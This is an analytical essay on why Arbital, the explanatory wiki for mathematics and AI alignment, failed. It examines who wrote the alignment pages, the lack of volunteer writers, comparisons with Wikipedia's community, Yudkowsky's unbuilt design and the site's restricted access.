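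A bigger problem is that the index seems to include only pages that at least two people edited. None of Christiano's posts are in the part counted here, but Arbital's index by likes does include them. In roughly the first quarter of that index, close to 60 of the alignment pages are Yudkowsky's, six are Christiano's, and Soares and Jessica Taylor, another researcher at MIRI, have one each. That puts Yudkowsky's share at about 90% instead of 99%. The sample favours pages that people liked, so neither figure is exact.

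Christiano's contributions were also of a different kind. One of the six is the home page of his blog on "AI control", and the other five are posts. "Modeling AI control with humans" begins with what he has "been trying to build", and others discuss his own proposals in the first person. Readers could learn a lot from them, but they weren't shared definitions that anyone might edit. If you count only concept pages, Yudkowsky's share goes back up.

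Other people also worked on Yudkowsky's pages. If the index by editor really is limited to pages with two or more editors, all 77 of the alignment pages he created had at least one other editor, though that editor's contribution could be anything from rewriting an argument to correcting a link. Others also asked useful questions. Zolayvar, for instance, asked whether unforeseen maximums were really distinct from edge instantiation. But almost nobody else started a new alignment page. Yudkowsky created fewer mathematics pages than Soares, and Stevens wasn't very far behind.

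The dates of the last edits are harder to establish. The archive has a full record for the page on which Andreev described the site. He created it on 30 March 2015 and published the last change on 8 August 2016, by which time seven people had worked on the text. Someone proposed two more edits in September 2019, more than a year and a half after the shutdown, but neither was published. For the alignment pages, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* gives only a rough range of 2015 to 2017.

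### Which terms caught on

Some of the best-known terms on Arbital were already in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and an Arbital page recommended his book *Superintelligence* as the best introduction to the field. Corrigibility was the subject of a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others. Arbital gave these ideas permanent pages with longer explanations. One person who reread the pages on LessWrong reported "a gain in crispness" even on the orthogonality thesis and corrigibility.

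This makes citations a poor measure of the site's influence. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, a recent paper on training AIs that don't resist being switched off, cites the 2015 paper for the problem. An academic who learned about corrigibility from Arbital would have good reason to cite the paper too, because citing a paper is more conventional than citing a wiki page that its authors may change.

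The terms that Arbital itself introduced are better evidence. Soares even created a tag for terminology that had originated on the site or was rare elsewhere. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post written for an alignment forum, adopts the name of the specimen page and shortens it to NUS. It also adds a step to the argument: the behaviour that the programmers banned was probably a high-scoring one, since the AI was attempting it. The older name survived as well, and people still wrote about the "nearest unblocked neighbor" in later discussions. "Fully updated deference" reached a wider audience. *Eliezer*, an index page for Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex, lists a post called "CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference". (CHAI is a research centre at Berkeley that works on AIs that are uncertain about human preferences.)

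Other Arbital terms caught on less. LessWrong's editors describe epistemic and instrumental efficiency as lesser known, and they think people often misunderstand "pivotal act", which means an action that makes a large positive difference to things a billion years from now. The archive still calls that page "Pivotal event". Researchers now use "misgeneralization" instead of "context disaster" for much the same problem. The name of the field has also changed from "value alignment theory", which many of the early pages use.

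On Arbital, an "optimization daemon" is what you get when you optimise something so hard that it becomes an optimiser itself, as natural selection did with the ancestors of humans. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, made the idea much better known under the term "mesa-optimizer". A reader commenting on *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, praised the paper but imagined that Yudkowsky had learned little from it and had thought that someone had finally made "'demons' palatable enough to publish".

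## The view that too few people had reason to write

Few people in 2016 knew enough about alignment to write Yudkowsky's pages for him. But Arbital was also short of writers on mathematics, a subject that far more people can teach. Andreev said this was because nearly everyone wanted to read good explanations but almost nobody would take the time to write them, even if they could.

Andreev came to this view slowly. According to the *Arbital postmortem*, the team got a lot of positive feedback when it described a site for intuitive mathematics. When he later described a debate platform, people answered "Hell yeah". In the comments on *What's up with Arbital?*, he wrote that these people were imagining "someone else writing all the content", some of which they would then read and maybe comment on.

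The best evidence for Andreev's view is that the same thing happened with two different products. For the debate platform, the team approached people who were excited about it and already blogged a lot, but even they did little. Andreev reasoned that anyone less keen would have done even less. He saw the same reluctance in himself, so he thought it would be hypocritical to be upset with anyone in particular. He hesitated to call it a problem because that felt like calling gravity a problem.

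A commenter under the postmortem had learned the same lesson from founding a startup that collected student reviews of colleges. He had expected about half of his more distant friends to spend 10 or 15 minutes writing about their own college, and was completely wrong. A good mathematical explanation takes far longer than that to write.

### Recruiting writers

The team did try to find writers. Besides holding the writing party and running the Slack channel, they contacted some forums and many individuals, and Yudkowsky promoted the mathematics site on Facebook. After the party, Arbital's blog reported that Soares was continuing an explanation of information theory and that another contributor was writing a guide to Bayes networks.

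They also set up projects, which were small drives to fill in one area of mathematics. According to Arbital's page on projects, editors first wrote an outline with an introduction and a list of needed pages. Someone with the rank of arbiter then checked that the project could be finished and that active editors, or people likely to become active, wanted to write it. If it passed, the arbiter chose stewards to look after it, and the home page advertised it.

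This procedure was elaborate for a site with about a dozen regular writers. Arbital's page index lists an outline on the universal property and a proposal on complex numbers, but nothing under the headings for featured, ongoing or completed projects. Editors may have filed some projects elsewhere.

At least some of the people who joined enjoyed it. One contributor, who posted lecture notes on Arbital after each class, wrote on the Dedekind's Army blog about meeting "some awesome people" and getting great feedback, and was considering organising another writing party.

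Andreev thought part of the problem was circular, because writers wanted readers and readers wanted good content. Most of Arbital's few readers had come for Bayes' theorem, so someone who spent ten hours on a page about group theory couldn't expect many readers. In *Arbital scope*, Bruylant (2016) advised people to work on pages that existing guides linked to, because more readers would find them.

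Andreev later decided that the solution would have been to attract bloggers who could bring their own readers. But nobody on the team had experience recruiting people or much liked doing it. In 2017 a reader said they could be persuaded to start writing, slowly, about set theory and analysis. Andreev replied, "I'm not into persuading people", and added that anyone who wanted to write should go for it. He had given up on the mathematics site by then, so he may have tried harder to persuade people in 2016.

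Most of this recruiting was for mathematics and the rest was for discussion, so it isn't much evidence about whether people would write about alignment. People were already posting technical alignment research on the Agent Foundations forum. Andreev later thought he could have pushed to move that forum to Arbital, since its users were "very reachable". But they might have written blog posts instead of concept pages, as Christiano mostly did.

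### Writing for a known reader

Andreev also blamed social media, which he thought "ate all the free time". He wrote that most people with 15 spare minutes would spend them on Facebook instead of creating claims and linking them to a new blog post. This can't be the whole explanation, because people with the same distractions were writing mathematics for free on other sites.

In 2016 the team asked Qiaochu Yuan to write for Arbital. He said he would think about it, but as far as he could remember, he never did more than make a few minor edits. In a comment under the postmortem, he tried to work out why he hadn't written more.

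Yuan liked answering questions on Math StackExchange, where people post mathematical questions and vote on the answers. If anything, he found it too easy and addictive. After he answered, he got upvotes or a comment thanking him for the clear explanation. Each question gave him a topic and a particular reader, so he could concentrate on whatever that person seemed most confused about.

He expected writing an Arbital page to be too much like writing a Wikipedia article, which had never excited him. He would have to pick the topic himself and wouldn't know whose confusion he was trying to clear up. If the page helped someone, he wouldn't know who, and he wouldn't get any credit. These reasons would have put him off writing even a single page, and he had further objections to writing a long sequence of pages with other people.

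Yuan was the kind of person Arbital needed, and he was already explaining mathematics to strangers for free. If others were like him, Andreev's claim was too broad, because many people may have been willing to write explanations but not in the form of wiki pages.

Arbital did offer some of what Yuan missed. Andreev's guide for authors suggested explaining any concept they were excited about or filling in one of the missing pages listed on the front page, though one reader, kai weynberg, looked for the list and couldn't find it. Readers could also leave likes, or select a passage and ask a question about it. Yuan admitted that he didn't remember how accurate his impression of the site had been. But most Arbital pages probably had few readers to leave likes or ask questions. An answer on Math StackExchange nearly always has at least one interested reader, the person who asked.

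Andreev had made much the same comparison the year before. He wrote that answering a question is quick and brings instant credit, while writing a wiki page takes a long time and brings much less. He also thought people were especially unwilling to do the extra work if their names weren't attached to it.

Attaching writers' names to pages might not be enough. In *multiuser wiki*, an exchange on the writer Gwern's website, someone who was thinking about importing Arbital into LessWrong considered listing wiki pages on their creators' profiles, but doubted that this would bring the pages much attention.

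Yuan's comment may also explain some of the early enthusiasm for Arbital. He wrote that in 2016 he had been responding partly to "mild perceived social pressure" to be enthusiastic. If other people felt the same pressure, some of the enthusiasm the team heard came from politeness rather than demand.

### Paying for pages

The team considered paying writers, but Andreev said this was "not scalable", because a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. His argument holds if the goal was to compete with Wikipedia, which has millions of articles. At ten hours each, just 1,000 explanations would take 10,000 hours. At an illustrative rate of $30 an hour, they would cost $300,000, which is everything Arbital raised from its investors and would have left nothing for the programmers.

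A reference work on alignment is a much smaller job. At the same rates, 300 pages would have cost $90,000, about 4% of what MIRI took in from donors that year. Thirty dollars an hour was probably too little for someone who understood alignment well in 2016, but even at $100 an hour the total would have been $300,000, and nobody would have needed to spend the same again on physics, economics and health.

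Finding people to pay would have been the harder part. Paying experts could buy more of their time, but there weren't many experts, and most had research to do.

In a sense, MIRI was already paying for the alignment pages, since expository writing was part of Yudkowsky's job there. When a reader asked how Yudkowsky's work on Arbital related to MIRI, Andreev pointed to the institute's published plans and said that explaining AI safety was important and that Yudkowsky was particularly suited to it. So the site's most productive alignment writer had a reason to write that didn't depend on likes, karma or the number of readers. A volunteer with a different job would have had to do the same work in their spare time.

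One commenter under *What's up with Arbital?* suggested paying writers mainly at the start. The team would ask potential writers what they wanted to read and pay for explanations of the most popular subjects. Those explanations would attract the first volunteers. After that, the team would pay only when contributions slowed or when nobody volunteered to explain a subject people wanted. The same commenter proposed a contest with a cash award, which would fix the cost in advance and let the team choose the best entries.

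The commenter had first suggested something closer to barter, in which a game theorist who wanted to read about complex analysis would write for the same site as an analyst who wanted to read about music theory, and so on in a circle. Andreev was sceptical because he didn't think he had ever seen a barter system succeed. Nobody in the thread answered the proposals for seed payments and a contest.

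Seed payments would have addressed the circular problem by giving readers something to read before the volunteers arrived. They would have done less for someone like Yuan. A larger audience might have brought him more thanks and credit, but he still wouldn't have had a particular person to write for.

A different doubt about prizes is whether the winners would have written the same things anyway. Andreev, posting as alexei, asked this elsewhere on LessWrong about a set of papers and blog posts, and wondered how much the money had motivated the winners.

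### How Wikipedia keeps its volunteers

Wikipedia is the obvious counterexample to this view. Its articles have no bylines and its writers rarely find out whom they have helped, yet it became the largest encyclopedia in history. One commenter on the postmortem pointed out that if Wikipedia didn't exist, readers of Yuan's account would be tempted to conclude that nothing like it could work.

Andreev guessed that Wikipedia had benefited from starting early, when people online had more of a sense of community. He also thought an encyclopedia entry was easier to write than a good explanation. A reader wasn't so sure about the second point, because an entry needs proper citations, and deriving something from first principles can be less work.

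Another commenter had contributed a little to Wikipedia in its early days, when citation standards were much lower, mainly to promote video games and other personal interests. Arbital couldn't make much use of that kind of enthusiasm in 2016, because Bruylant's page on its scope limited it to mathematics and closely related subjects, and excluded even biographies of mathematicians. Someone could have drafted a page about a video game, but it wouldn't have appeared in anyone else's search results.

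The most informed answer came from a commenter called Jan in a reply, evidently the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit. He was the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia and later became an administrator and a member of its arbitration committee. He had watched attempts to compete with Wikipedia, including Google's Knol, and had expected them all to fail.

According to Kulveit, most of Wikipedia was written by a dedicated community with a complex internal organisation, including hierarchies and social rewards. He calls the idea that it is mostly the work of random visitors who click the edit button "complete nonsense". Much of his own early work was translating documents about community norms and setting up processes for giving feedback and resolving disputes. He wanted a system in which editors didn't attack each other and good work raised a person's standing, and he thought that how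 to design one was far from obvious.

He agreed that an altruistic wish to collect human knowledge is a background motive for most Wikipedians. But he thought they keep going from day to day because they work with other dedicated people, get feedback and see others improve on their edits. Even some kinds of conflict help, in his view. Editors who do valuable work also gain responsibility, official roles and power, and that power is considerable because Wikipedia so often appears on the first page of Google's results. He saw an "almost complete lack" of this kind of community design in Andreev's account of Arbital, and added that designing a community is different from acquiring users.

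If Kulveit is right, the missing byline matters less than it seems. Wikipedia's volunteers generally work under pseudonyms, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013). The public doesn't know who they are, but other editors can recognise a pseudonym, come to trust the person using it and give that person more authority.

Someone who had edited the Lithuanian Wikipedia described similar rewards in *Should we use wiki to improve knowledge management*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Page-view statistics were motivating, and editors talked on discussion pages and in a Skype channel. They also gave each other "awards", just pieces of HTML to display on a user page. Because the site was small, this editor knew that the administrators would notice every new contribution, and wanted to impress them without having met them. On a small wiki, the other editors can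 be the known readers that Yuan had assumed a wiki couldn't give him.

Wikipedia's organisers still work to give people reasons to write. Wikimedia Czech Republic's calendar for early summer 2025 lists regular meet-ups in Olomouc and Brno, an editing session in Prague, and a science-writing drive with a magazine subscription as a prize. Such efforts don't always keep people, and in 2013 MIT Technology Review reported that Wikipedia's community was shrinking.

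Arbital had copied more of this than Kulveit's criticism suggests. Its front page called growing the community the "top priority". A user could become trusted after a few good edits and then edit most pages directly. Volunteer reviewers approved changes, helped writers improve their pages and promoted other users, while arbiters handled disputes. Pages had quality grades from Stub to A-Class, much like Wikipedia's.

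In his reply to Kulveit, Andreev said that Bruylant had worked part time on community design, including running the Slack channel and writing guidelines. Andreev thought Bruylant "certainly had the right experience" because he had worked with the Wikipedia community, but agreed with Kulveit overall. Yudkowsky has said that he designed incentives for writers that the team never got round to building. Arbital's page on learning from Wikipedia discusses notability, neutrality and expertise, among other topics, but not why anyone volunteers to edit.

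Kulveit's "almost complete lack" is therefore too strong, but Arbital's ranks were worth little. A promotion mostly meant more work on pages few people read, whereas senior Wikipedians have influence because so many people read Wikipedia. A wiki can evidently get past this stage, since the Czech Wikipedia had almost no users when Kulveit joined. But Wikipedia already existed in other languages, so newcomers could see what they were helping to build, and Kulveit could translate many of the rules instead of inventing them.

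## The view that the intended design was never built

A commenter on the *Arbital postmortem* wrote that the site didn't seem to have a good story about incentives. Another replied, "I designed a solution from the start, I'm not stupid," and added that it didn't get implemented in time. The second commenter was evidently Yudkowsky, since he had designed the site and others in the thread mention reading his comments.

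According to a second, fuller comment, evidently also his, the planned Arbital would have given people incentives to write, but the project ran out of time before the team built those features. He had never expected any version the team did build to attract lots of users, and he had said so. On this view, Yuan and the others who didn't write for Arbital were turning down an unfinished product, so their reluctance isn't evidence against the intended design.

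Andreev's account supports part of this. He remembered Yudkowsky arguing in 2015 that he could tell when they were building things correctly and could bring in users as soon as the product was ready, so Yudkowsky probably didn't come up with this explanation after the site failed. It's much harder to say whether the users would have come. Andreev wrote that the product never got ready enough to test Yudkowsky's claim, and that holding out until it was might even have been the better path.

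### How much was missing

Comparing the site with the 55-page document that Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, Andreev estimated that the team had implemented about 15% of the full vision. The estimate appears in *All of alexei's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects what Andreev posted on LessWrong as alexei. He also guessed that describing the existing site precisely enough for a stranger to rebuild it would take about 200 pages. At that level of detail, instructions for the whole vision would run to more than 1,300 pages.

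The 15% is only a rough guess, and it doesn't measure how important the missing parts were. A site with 15% of its planned features could include everything that matters to writers, while one with 90% could lack the feature that would have brought them in.

The team followed Yudkowsky's direction for about a year and a half. At that pace, the whole vision would have taken ten years, so the team had built about 15% of it. Andreev thought that better priorities could have sped up development by about 25%, but this would have raised the share only to about 19%. The team could have built the incentives in time only by giving them higher priority.

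It's not clear why nobody did. Rating and karma came last in the five-part plan, so if the incentives depended on them, as seems likely, the incentives were always going to be late. One commenter found it curious that the team had put off such features for years. Another pointed out that if the team had enough time to switch to something different, it must have had time for incentives. The second objection is a bit unfair to Yudkowsky, who was no longer choosing the features by the time of that switch. But he had chosen them until then, and his requests included the question-and-answer system and the private copies of the site, which hardly anyone used. Andreev blamed both himself and Yudkowsky for the poor priorities.

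Two people in the thread asked Yudkowsky to describe his solution, and neither got an answer there. The closest public hint is the planned "karma and dominion system", which would have given experts more say, a little like the authority that Kulveit thought motivated Wikipedia's editors. But Yudkowsky didn't say whether this system was the solution he meant, and without a description nobody can judge whether his solution would have worked on someone like Yuan.

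One commenter adapted a line of G. K. Chesterton's about Christianity, writing that Arbital had been "found difficult [to make] and not tried", and wondered whether someone should try again. Andreev agreed that there was a good case that the vision hadn't been fully tried. This doesn't really contradict his statement in *What’s up with Arbital?* that the team tried to solve explanations and debate and failed, because the team had only part of Yudkowsky's design for explanations and used mostly its own design for debate.

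### Whether anyone else could have built it

Andreev didn't think another attempt was possible, because the exact design existed only in Yudkowsky's head, which would make him the bottleneck. The alternative was to find someone who thought like Yudkowsky and could join full time, but the team had looked and found no one.

Habryka, who joined Arbital after Andreev went on his break in 2017, agreed. His impression was that Yudkowsky's written material wasn't comprehensive enough for anyone to reconstruct what he had in mind. Several long conversations didn't seem to be enough either, since people would still quickly propose things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. Habryka never talked to Yudkowsky directly while he worked there, so he was presumably relying on his colleagues' experience. But his impression matches the experience of Andreev, who had worked with Yudkowsky from the start.

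Others found this hard to accept. The commenter Said Achmiz pointed out that Yudkowsky had a keyboard, a computer and the internet. Achmiz suggested that if Yudkowsky was too busy to type up the design, he could explain it to someone and publish the recording, or the team could release its notes. Another reader thought that people who can't write a clear specification shouldn't try to run a software project, and compared putting them in charge to hiring a developer who can't code.

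Adam Zerner suggested that, as a compromise, someone could take the broad outline from the 55-page document and use their own judgement for the details. The result wouldn't match Yudkowsky's idea exactly, but Zerner didn't see why it had to. Andreev answered that the broad outline was hard to get right too. He also predicted that Yudkowsky would say any feature built differently would work less well or not at all.

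If Andreev was right about that, almost no experiment could count against the design. Anyone who built an approximation and failed to attract writers would be told they had built the wrong thing. Yudkowsky could still be right, since some products do depend on details. But lack of time becomes a weaker explanation for the project's failure, because a programmer with ten more years would still have needed approval at every step from Yudkowsky, who had another job.

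There are also reasons to doubt that the complete design would have been popular. One commenter argued that people underestimate how tiring it is to learn a site's own concepts, and that a design built around one person's complicated way of working won't appeal to many others. New writers on Arbital already had to learn about requisites, lenses, paths and summaries, and the complete design would have had several times as many parts as the site did. Andreev thought that Schwartz, the designer who had pushed him to drop features, was wrong about some specifics but right about the deeper problem, which was that the site had too many parts and people weren't using a lot of them.

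Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky should be treated as an authority on designing communities, when the first version of LessWrong, which he founded, had declined even while the rationalist community was growing. Someone replied that it was very weird to call LessWrong a failure when it had been home to a lot of excellent writing for years and had declined because nobody maintained it. The example is weak evidence either way about how well a site built to Yudkowsky's own design would do, because the old forum ran on Reddit's code.

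### An adviser with a veto

Yudkowsky was officially an adviser to Arbital. Achmiz asked whether advisers commonly had so much control over what a startup's founder did, and the entire reply was "No."

One commenter believed that Yudkowsky could in practice have ended the project and returned the investors' money, but didn't know the legal arrangement. Yudkowsky's power was probably informal, since Andreev and most of the investors had backed the project because of him.

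According to Andreev, Yudkowsky frequently overruled the team when it tried to do things its own way. Andreev thought Yudkowsky always had a decent reason, but that the team often had a point too. Once they had built something Yudkowsky's way, they couldn't predict what should come next, so they had to wait for him. The team also got very little feedback from anyone else, because there were hardly any other users.

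The team spent a lot of time revising the requisites system, partly because Yudkowsky was consistently dissatisfied with it. They were trying to get about 30 pages to work in just the right way. Andreev later thought that they should have accepted the system as good enough, and that more pages and more writers would have settled many of their internal debates. He found it especially painful to build features for a specific problem Yudkowsky had and then see that even Yudkowsky didn't use them.

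Andreev often joked that they would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. But he also remembered complicated features that suddenly came together and then seemed obvious, and he was still astonished by the overall vision. He concluded that the person running a project should never accept a decision that doesn't make sense to them, because otherwise the strategy ends up with parts they can't explain, and they can't learn from its mistakes. He didn't think this meant founders should refuse to build things they don't yet understand, because he had learned a lot by doing so.

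After the team took over in 2016 and no longer faced Yudkowsky's veto, Andreev wrote, their pace "really slowed down" and took a while to recover. The three of them now shared responsibility for the product and argued about it down to minute details. The slowdown suggests that the veto had not been the main thing delaying them. Andreev came to think that each area of a company needs a single person in charge.

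The takeover also ended any chance of finishing the original design. Users made little use of the claims and blog posts that replaced it, but Yudkowsky can reasonably say that they weren't his product. It is harder for him to explain why, in the year and a half before the takeover, his one full-time programmer, and later three, didn't build the part that he thought would bring in writers.

### Format or prose

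The features for readers are easier to judge, because the team did build many of them and the Bayes guide used them. Readers loved the guide, but Andreev couldn't tell whether Arbital's format had helped or Yudkowsky had simply written it well. He also thought readers didn't appreciate what the software did for them, and asked how you could show someone that they could have had a much worse experience.

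One person commented on the postmortem that the guide had taught them and their daughter to reason with Bayes' rule, after they had given up on understanding it. This suggests that the guide was better than whatever they had tried before, but good prose alone could explain that. The team's survey has the same problem, since the people who praised the guide had seen the text and the format together. While adjusting the guide, the team worked on retention, the share of readers who kept going. Retention figures can show that one version of the guide kept more readers than the last, but not that either was better than an ordinary web page.

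The team could have tested this by giving the same text to two random groups of readers. One group would have read it as ordinary pages in a fixed order, and the other would have used the guide with its opening question, summaries and separate routes. Both groups would then have solved a new problem, perhaps about a different disease with different numbers. Any clear difference in their scores would have come from the format, because both groups would have read Yudkowsky's prose. Repeating the test with another writer's explanation would have shown whether the format also helped less skilled writers.

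Arbital probably had enough readers for this test. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers takes about 400 people in each group. At Andreev's estimate of 50 to 200 readers a day, the test would have taken 40 to 160 days even if only one in ten had answered the final problem. The team would also have had to count the people who gave up, because a format that drove away weaker readers would otherwise have looked better than it was.

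Yudkowsky's older essay on the same theorem could have served as a rougher comparison. It had the same author and a plain format, but different text. However, the team redirected the essay's readers to the new guide, so the two never competed for the same visitors.

A commenter with startup experience suggested an even simpler option for the start, which was to write some content and put it on a static website with all of Arbital's features for readers and none of its editing tools. He estimated that this would have taken about a week of coding by hand. That seems optimistic for a system that chose pages for each reader, but a few fixed routes through a single guide wouldn't have needed such a system.

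A commenter on the 2019 archive of the site wrote that its "fancy wiki features" had never added much to the value of the text, at most about 30% over publishing it in an existing format and venue. He mentioned an analysis but didn't give it, so the number is just a guess. People who want an archive can also probably already follow the text, while the features were mainly for people who couldn't.

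Features that made Yudkowsky's 250,000 words only 30% more valuable could still be worth having. But if value rises in proportion to length, another 75,000 words would have added as much, and writing them would have been much cheaper than two years of software development.

Some people valued the software more highly. One commenter thought that much of Arbital's value lay in its code, just as MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia, would still be important if Wikipedia disappeared. Andreev wrote in 2018 that he would struggle to find a better website for writing explanations, largely because of its features. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had written most of them, but by then he had given up on the company and was frank about its other faults.

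Andreev wrote in the postmortem that much of what made Arbital good was the full combination of its parts. But when someone asked which parts LessWrong could copy, he replied that nearly all of them were very modular, and that only the system for building paths would be hard. If his reply is right, a partial version of Arbital should already have had some of the benefits of the whole, and the 15% was a fairer test of the reading features than Yudkowsky's defenders might accept. It still didn't test the incentives, because making pages easier to read doesn't give people a reason to write them.

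### What happened to the code and the design

Several people were eager for the open-source release that Andreev had predicted. The commenter who had mentioned MediaWiki wanted his own copy for writing about charities to donate to, and offered to contribute documentation and scripts so others could run it too.

Neither the code nor the 55-page document seems to have been released since, although Andreev had said that Yudkowsky might edit and publish the document some day. People who want to copy the site as it was can still read an overview of its features that Andreev wrote for Arbital, but it doesn't cover how the incentives would have worked.

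Andreev advised anyone interested to start their own project and borrow whatever they liked from Arbital. He warned that the idea had become "extremely sticky" and said they should first find a problem people wanted solved. He expected parts of Arbital to turn up in other products, but said he would be very surprised if anyone built the whole package within five years.

By the time LessWrong took over the pages, nobody could log in to Arbital. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team chose not to keep the original site running and moved "a decent chunk" of its features to LessWrong.

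## The view that the site stayed closed and its demand untested

When Andreev told LessWrong in 2017 that Arbital hadn't found enough writers, several readers were surprised because they had thought the site was still closed. He addressed his post, *What's up with Arbital?*, to people who followed the project through "whispers, rumors, and clairvoyant divination". He was apologising for poor communication, but one commenter thought the joke explained the shortage of writers, since people who only hear rumours about a site don't assume they can write for it. Another asked whether the team had really kept the site invite-only without promoting it and then concluded that it failed because too few people contributed.

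On one of Arbital's pages, the team described the site as "fundamentally collaborative" and open to contributions from everyone. The archived copy of that page shows 2,591 views, so few people can have read it.

### Who could write, and where

The rules on who could contribute changed several times. In 2016, while the company was still looking for investors, only people it had invited could edit or comment. By August, according to Andreev's overview of the features, the public could propose edits to every mathematics page. Any logged-in user could also create a page, according to Arbital's instructions for new writers, but it stayed unlisted until the writer submitted it and a reviewer approved it. So "closed" is too strong a word for the mathematics site, which was open but moderated.

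Alignment was different because it fell outside Bruylant's limits on what the site would accept. A stranger could have published a good page about corrigibility, but the site would have labelled it unapproved and hidden it from other people's searches.

When the team turned to discussion, it returned to invitations, planning to grow "slowly and carefully" until the site had a reliable way to promote good content. The team worried about Eternal September, the decline of an online community when newcomers join faster than they can learn its customs. It also wanted to see how a manageable number of people used the features before letting in more.

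The restrictions were still visible in 2017. One reader opened a discussion and found a button labelled "Propose comment" instead of a text box. Andreev explained that the page's owner had to approve each comment because the team had worried, "somewhat prematurely", about trolls. He denied that this made the site invite-only, since anyone could start a blog there and decide which comments to accept. His critic answered that visitors could propose a comment but still had to wait for someone to approve it, whereas most blogs that take comments let people post them directly.

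Because of the button, at least one reader responded to an Arbital post elsewhere. A team member called Eric had shared the post on Facebook, and the reader replied there because Facebook had a text field. This reader had been involved in Citizendium, a failed rival to Wikipedia, and thought the key difference between the two sites was how easily anyone could contribute.

Other people had trouble getting that far. One tried to create an account and failed, though Andreev said sign-up was working again. Another asked how to contribute and was told there was a waitlist.

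The pages were also slow, and Andreev warned that some could take 30 seconds to load. One reader with a fast computer saw an almost blank page for about ten seconds, with no sign that more was coming, and then the browser froze for perhaps another ten before the text appeared. Another reader thought the index of alignment pages was empty and wondered whether it needed Flash.

Few people were likely to reach that index from LessWrong. A commenter on the *Arbital postmortem* searched Google for links from the forum to Arbital and found none outside the forum's wiki, which had few readers. Someone replied that one of their own posts contained a link, so the search was incomplete, but they agreed that the team hadn't done enough to attract users. They had also found the alignment pages only by accident. Another reader called the pages "amazing" and rated them above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*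 for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety.

### Why the doors stayed shut

The team first replied that it had invited people, through its mathematics outreach and Yudkowsky's promotion on Facebook. But that outreach had bypassed LessWrong, and Andreev admitted that the team had approached only a few people about debate, because it hadn't decided what form the debate should take. The team had considered opening the site to everyone several times. Sometimes it held back because the site wasn't ready, but Andreev thought that on one of those occasions it probably should have gone ahead.

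A critic suggested letting people play freely and learning from what they did, instead of building a maze and expecting the mice to enjoy it. Andreev said the team had planned to do that if it couldn't work out how to build a "joyful maze", but that doing it well would still take a lot of work.

Andreev doesn't account for the number of less keen people when he argues that they would have done even less than the bloggers. If ten bloggers each have a one-in-five chance of becoming regular writers, a site can expect two from this group. If 10,000 readers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, it can expect ten. Strangers can be much less keen on average and still supply most of the writers, as long as there are enough of them and nothing turns them away.

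Yudkowsky gave a different reason for keeping the site closed in *Solving online explanations* on Arbital: the karma features for managing crowds didn't exist yet. Karma came last in the original plan, so waiting for it would have kept the site closed for years.

Arbital probably didn't need to wait. The fake accounts on the old LessWrong show that the danger was real, but a site with a dozen regular writers has few people to manage. The team could already promote people by hand, through Arbital's ranks of trusted users and reviewers. Reviewers would have struggled to do this for thousands of people, but they would have faced that problem only if the site had attracted that many.

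One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky was limiting Arbital's readership on purpose. The commenter thought he could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month, and didn't believe he had overlooked something so easy. Another had assumed at the time that the site was under construction and that Yudkowsky was avoiding attention from "randoms". Nobody on the team confirmed this in the thread, but it fits Yudkowsky's view of when to release a product to users.

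### The argument about early users

Andreev had wanted users early so that he could check whether he was building the right thing. Yudkowsky thought people couldn't give meaningful feedback on a product until they could see and use it. *Blind Empiricism* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a chapter of the book *Inadequate Equilibria*, presents a version of this argument as a dialogue with "Startup Founder 1", whom Andreev later identified as himself.

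In the dialogue, the founder wants to show people a primitive version as soon as possible. Yudkowsky predicts that they won't want it. He argues that a minimum viable product must be "the best tool in the world for some particular task", because otherwise people have no reason to switch to it. If they reject anything less, the founder has learned nothing about the finished product. The founder replies that no battle plan survives contact with reality. He says he is disheartened because one group has already turned down an early version. Yudkowsky thinks he could have predicted that too, since the group had better tools for its purpose.

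He did see some use for unfinished software. A founder could have a friend try it, predict what the friend would dislike, and find out what needed fixing first. But he objected to treating a refusal to adopt the product as proof that the idea was bad.

Yudkowsky warned that his account of the conversation was unfair and biased. A commenter, Raemon, thought Yudkowsky could have spent an hour checking it with the people involved. But Peter McCluskey thought he recognised the founder, and said the dialogue sounded like a conversation the two men would have. McCluskey agreed with the founder on some points, arguing that releasing early can stop people from building elaborate theories when simpler ones would do, and from trusting too much in their ability to predict what users want.

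The two positions are closer than they appear in the dialogue. ChristianKl pointed out that in *The Lean Startup*, a standard book on the method, Eric Ries tells founders to list the assumptions their business depends on and then build products to test them. Yudkowsky was asking for much the same thing, a prediction followed by an experiment.

Arbital didn't really follow either version of the advice. Yudkowsky was right that the versions the team built wouldn't attract lots of users, but predicting that an unfinished product will fail is fairly safe. It would have been more useful to predict which features would bring in writers, and roughly how many writers, so that the team could build those features and count the writers who came.

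There is also some evidence that Arbital had reached Yudkowsky's standard for one task, writing explanations. If Andreev was right that a better site for this was hard to find, the team had built the best tool for the job, and most people still didn't want to do it. Yudkowsky could answer that the missing incentives were meant to solve that problem.

### Tests that needed little or no software

A commenter called edanm, who had founded a startup that failed and then a software company that Autodesk bought, thought the dialogue was the weakest part of Yudkowsky's book. He thought founders should test their assumptions quickly, often by faking large parts of the product, and might not need to build anything at all.

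He listed three things the Arbital team had assumed and suggested a test for each. Andreev thought of a fourth test when he looked back on 2015.

| Assumption | Cheap test | What the team found out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| People will write explanations for nothing | Ask them for pages before building the product | About a dozen people wrote regularly |
| Arbital's format is better for readers | Put finished text on a simple site with the reading features and no editing tools | Readers loved the Bayes guide, possibly just for its prose |
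| Readers will want more | Publish one guide and ask them to join a newsletter or donate | 77% of those surveyed wanted to learn other topics in a similar way |
| People will want the full design once they understand it | Print detailed pictures of the screens and show them to potential users | People who saw an early version in April 2015 were lukewarm |

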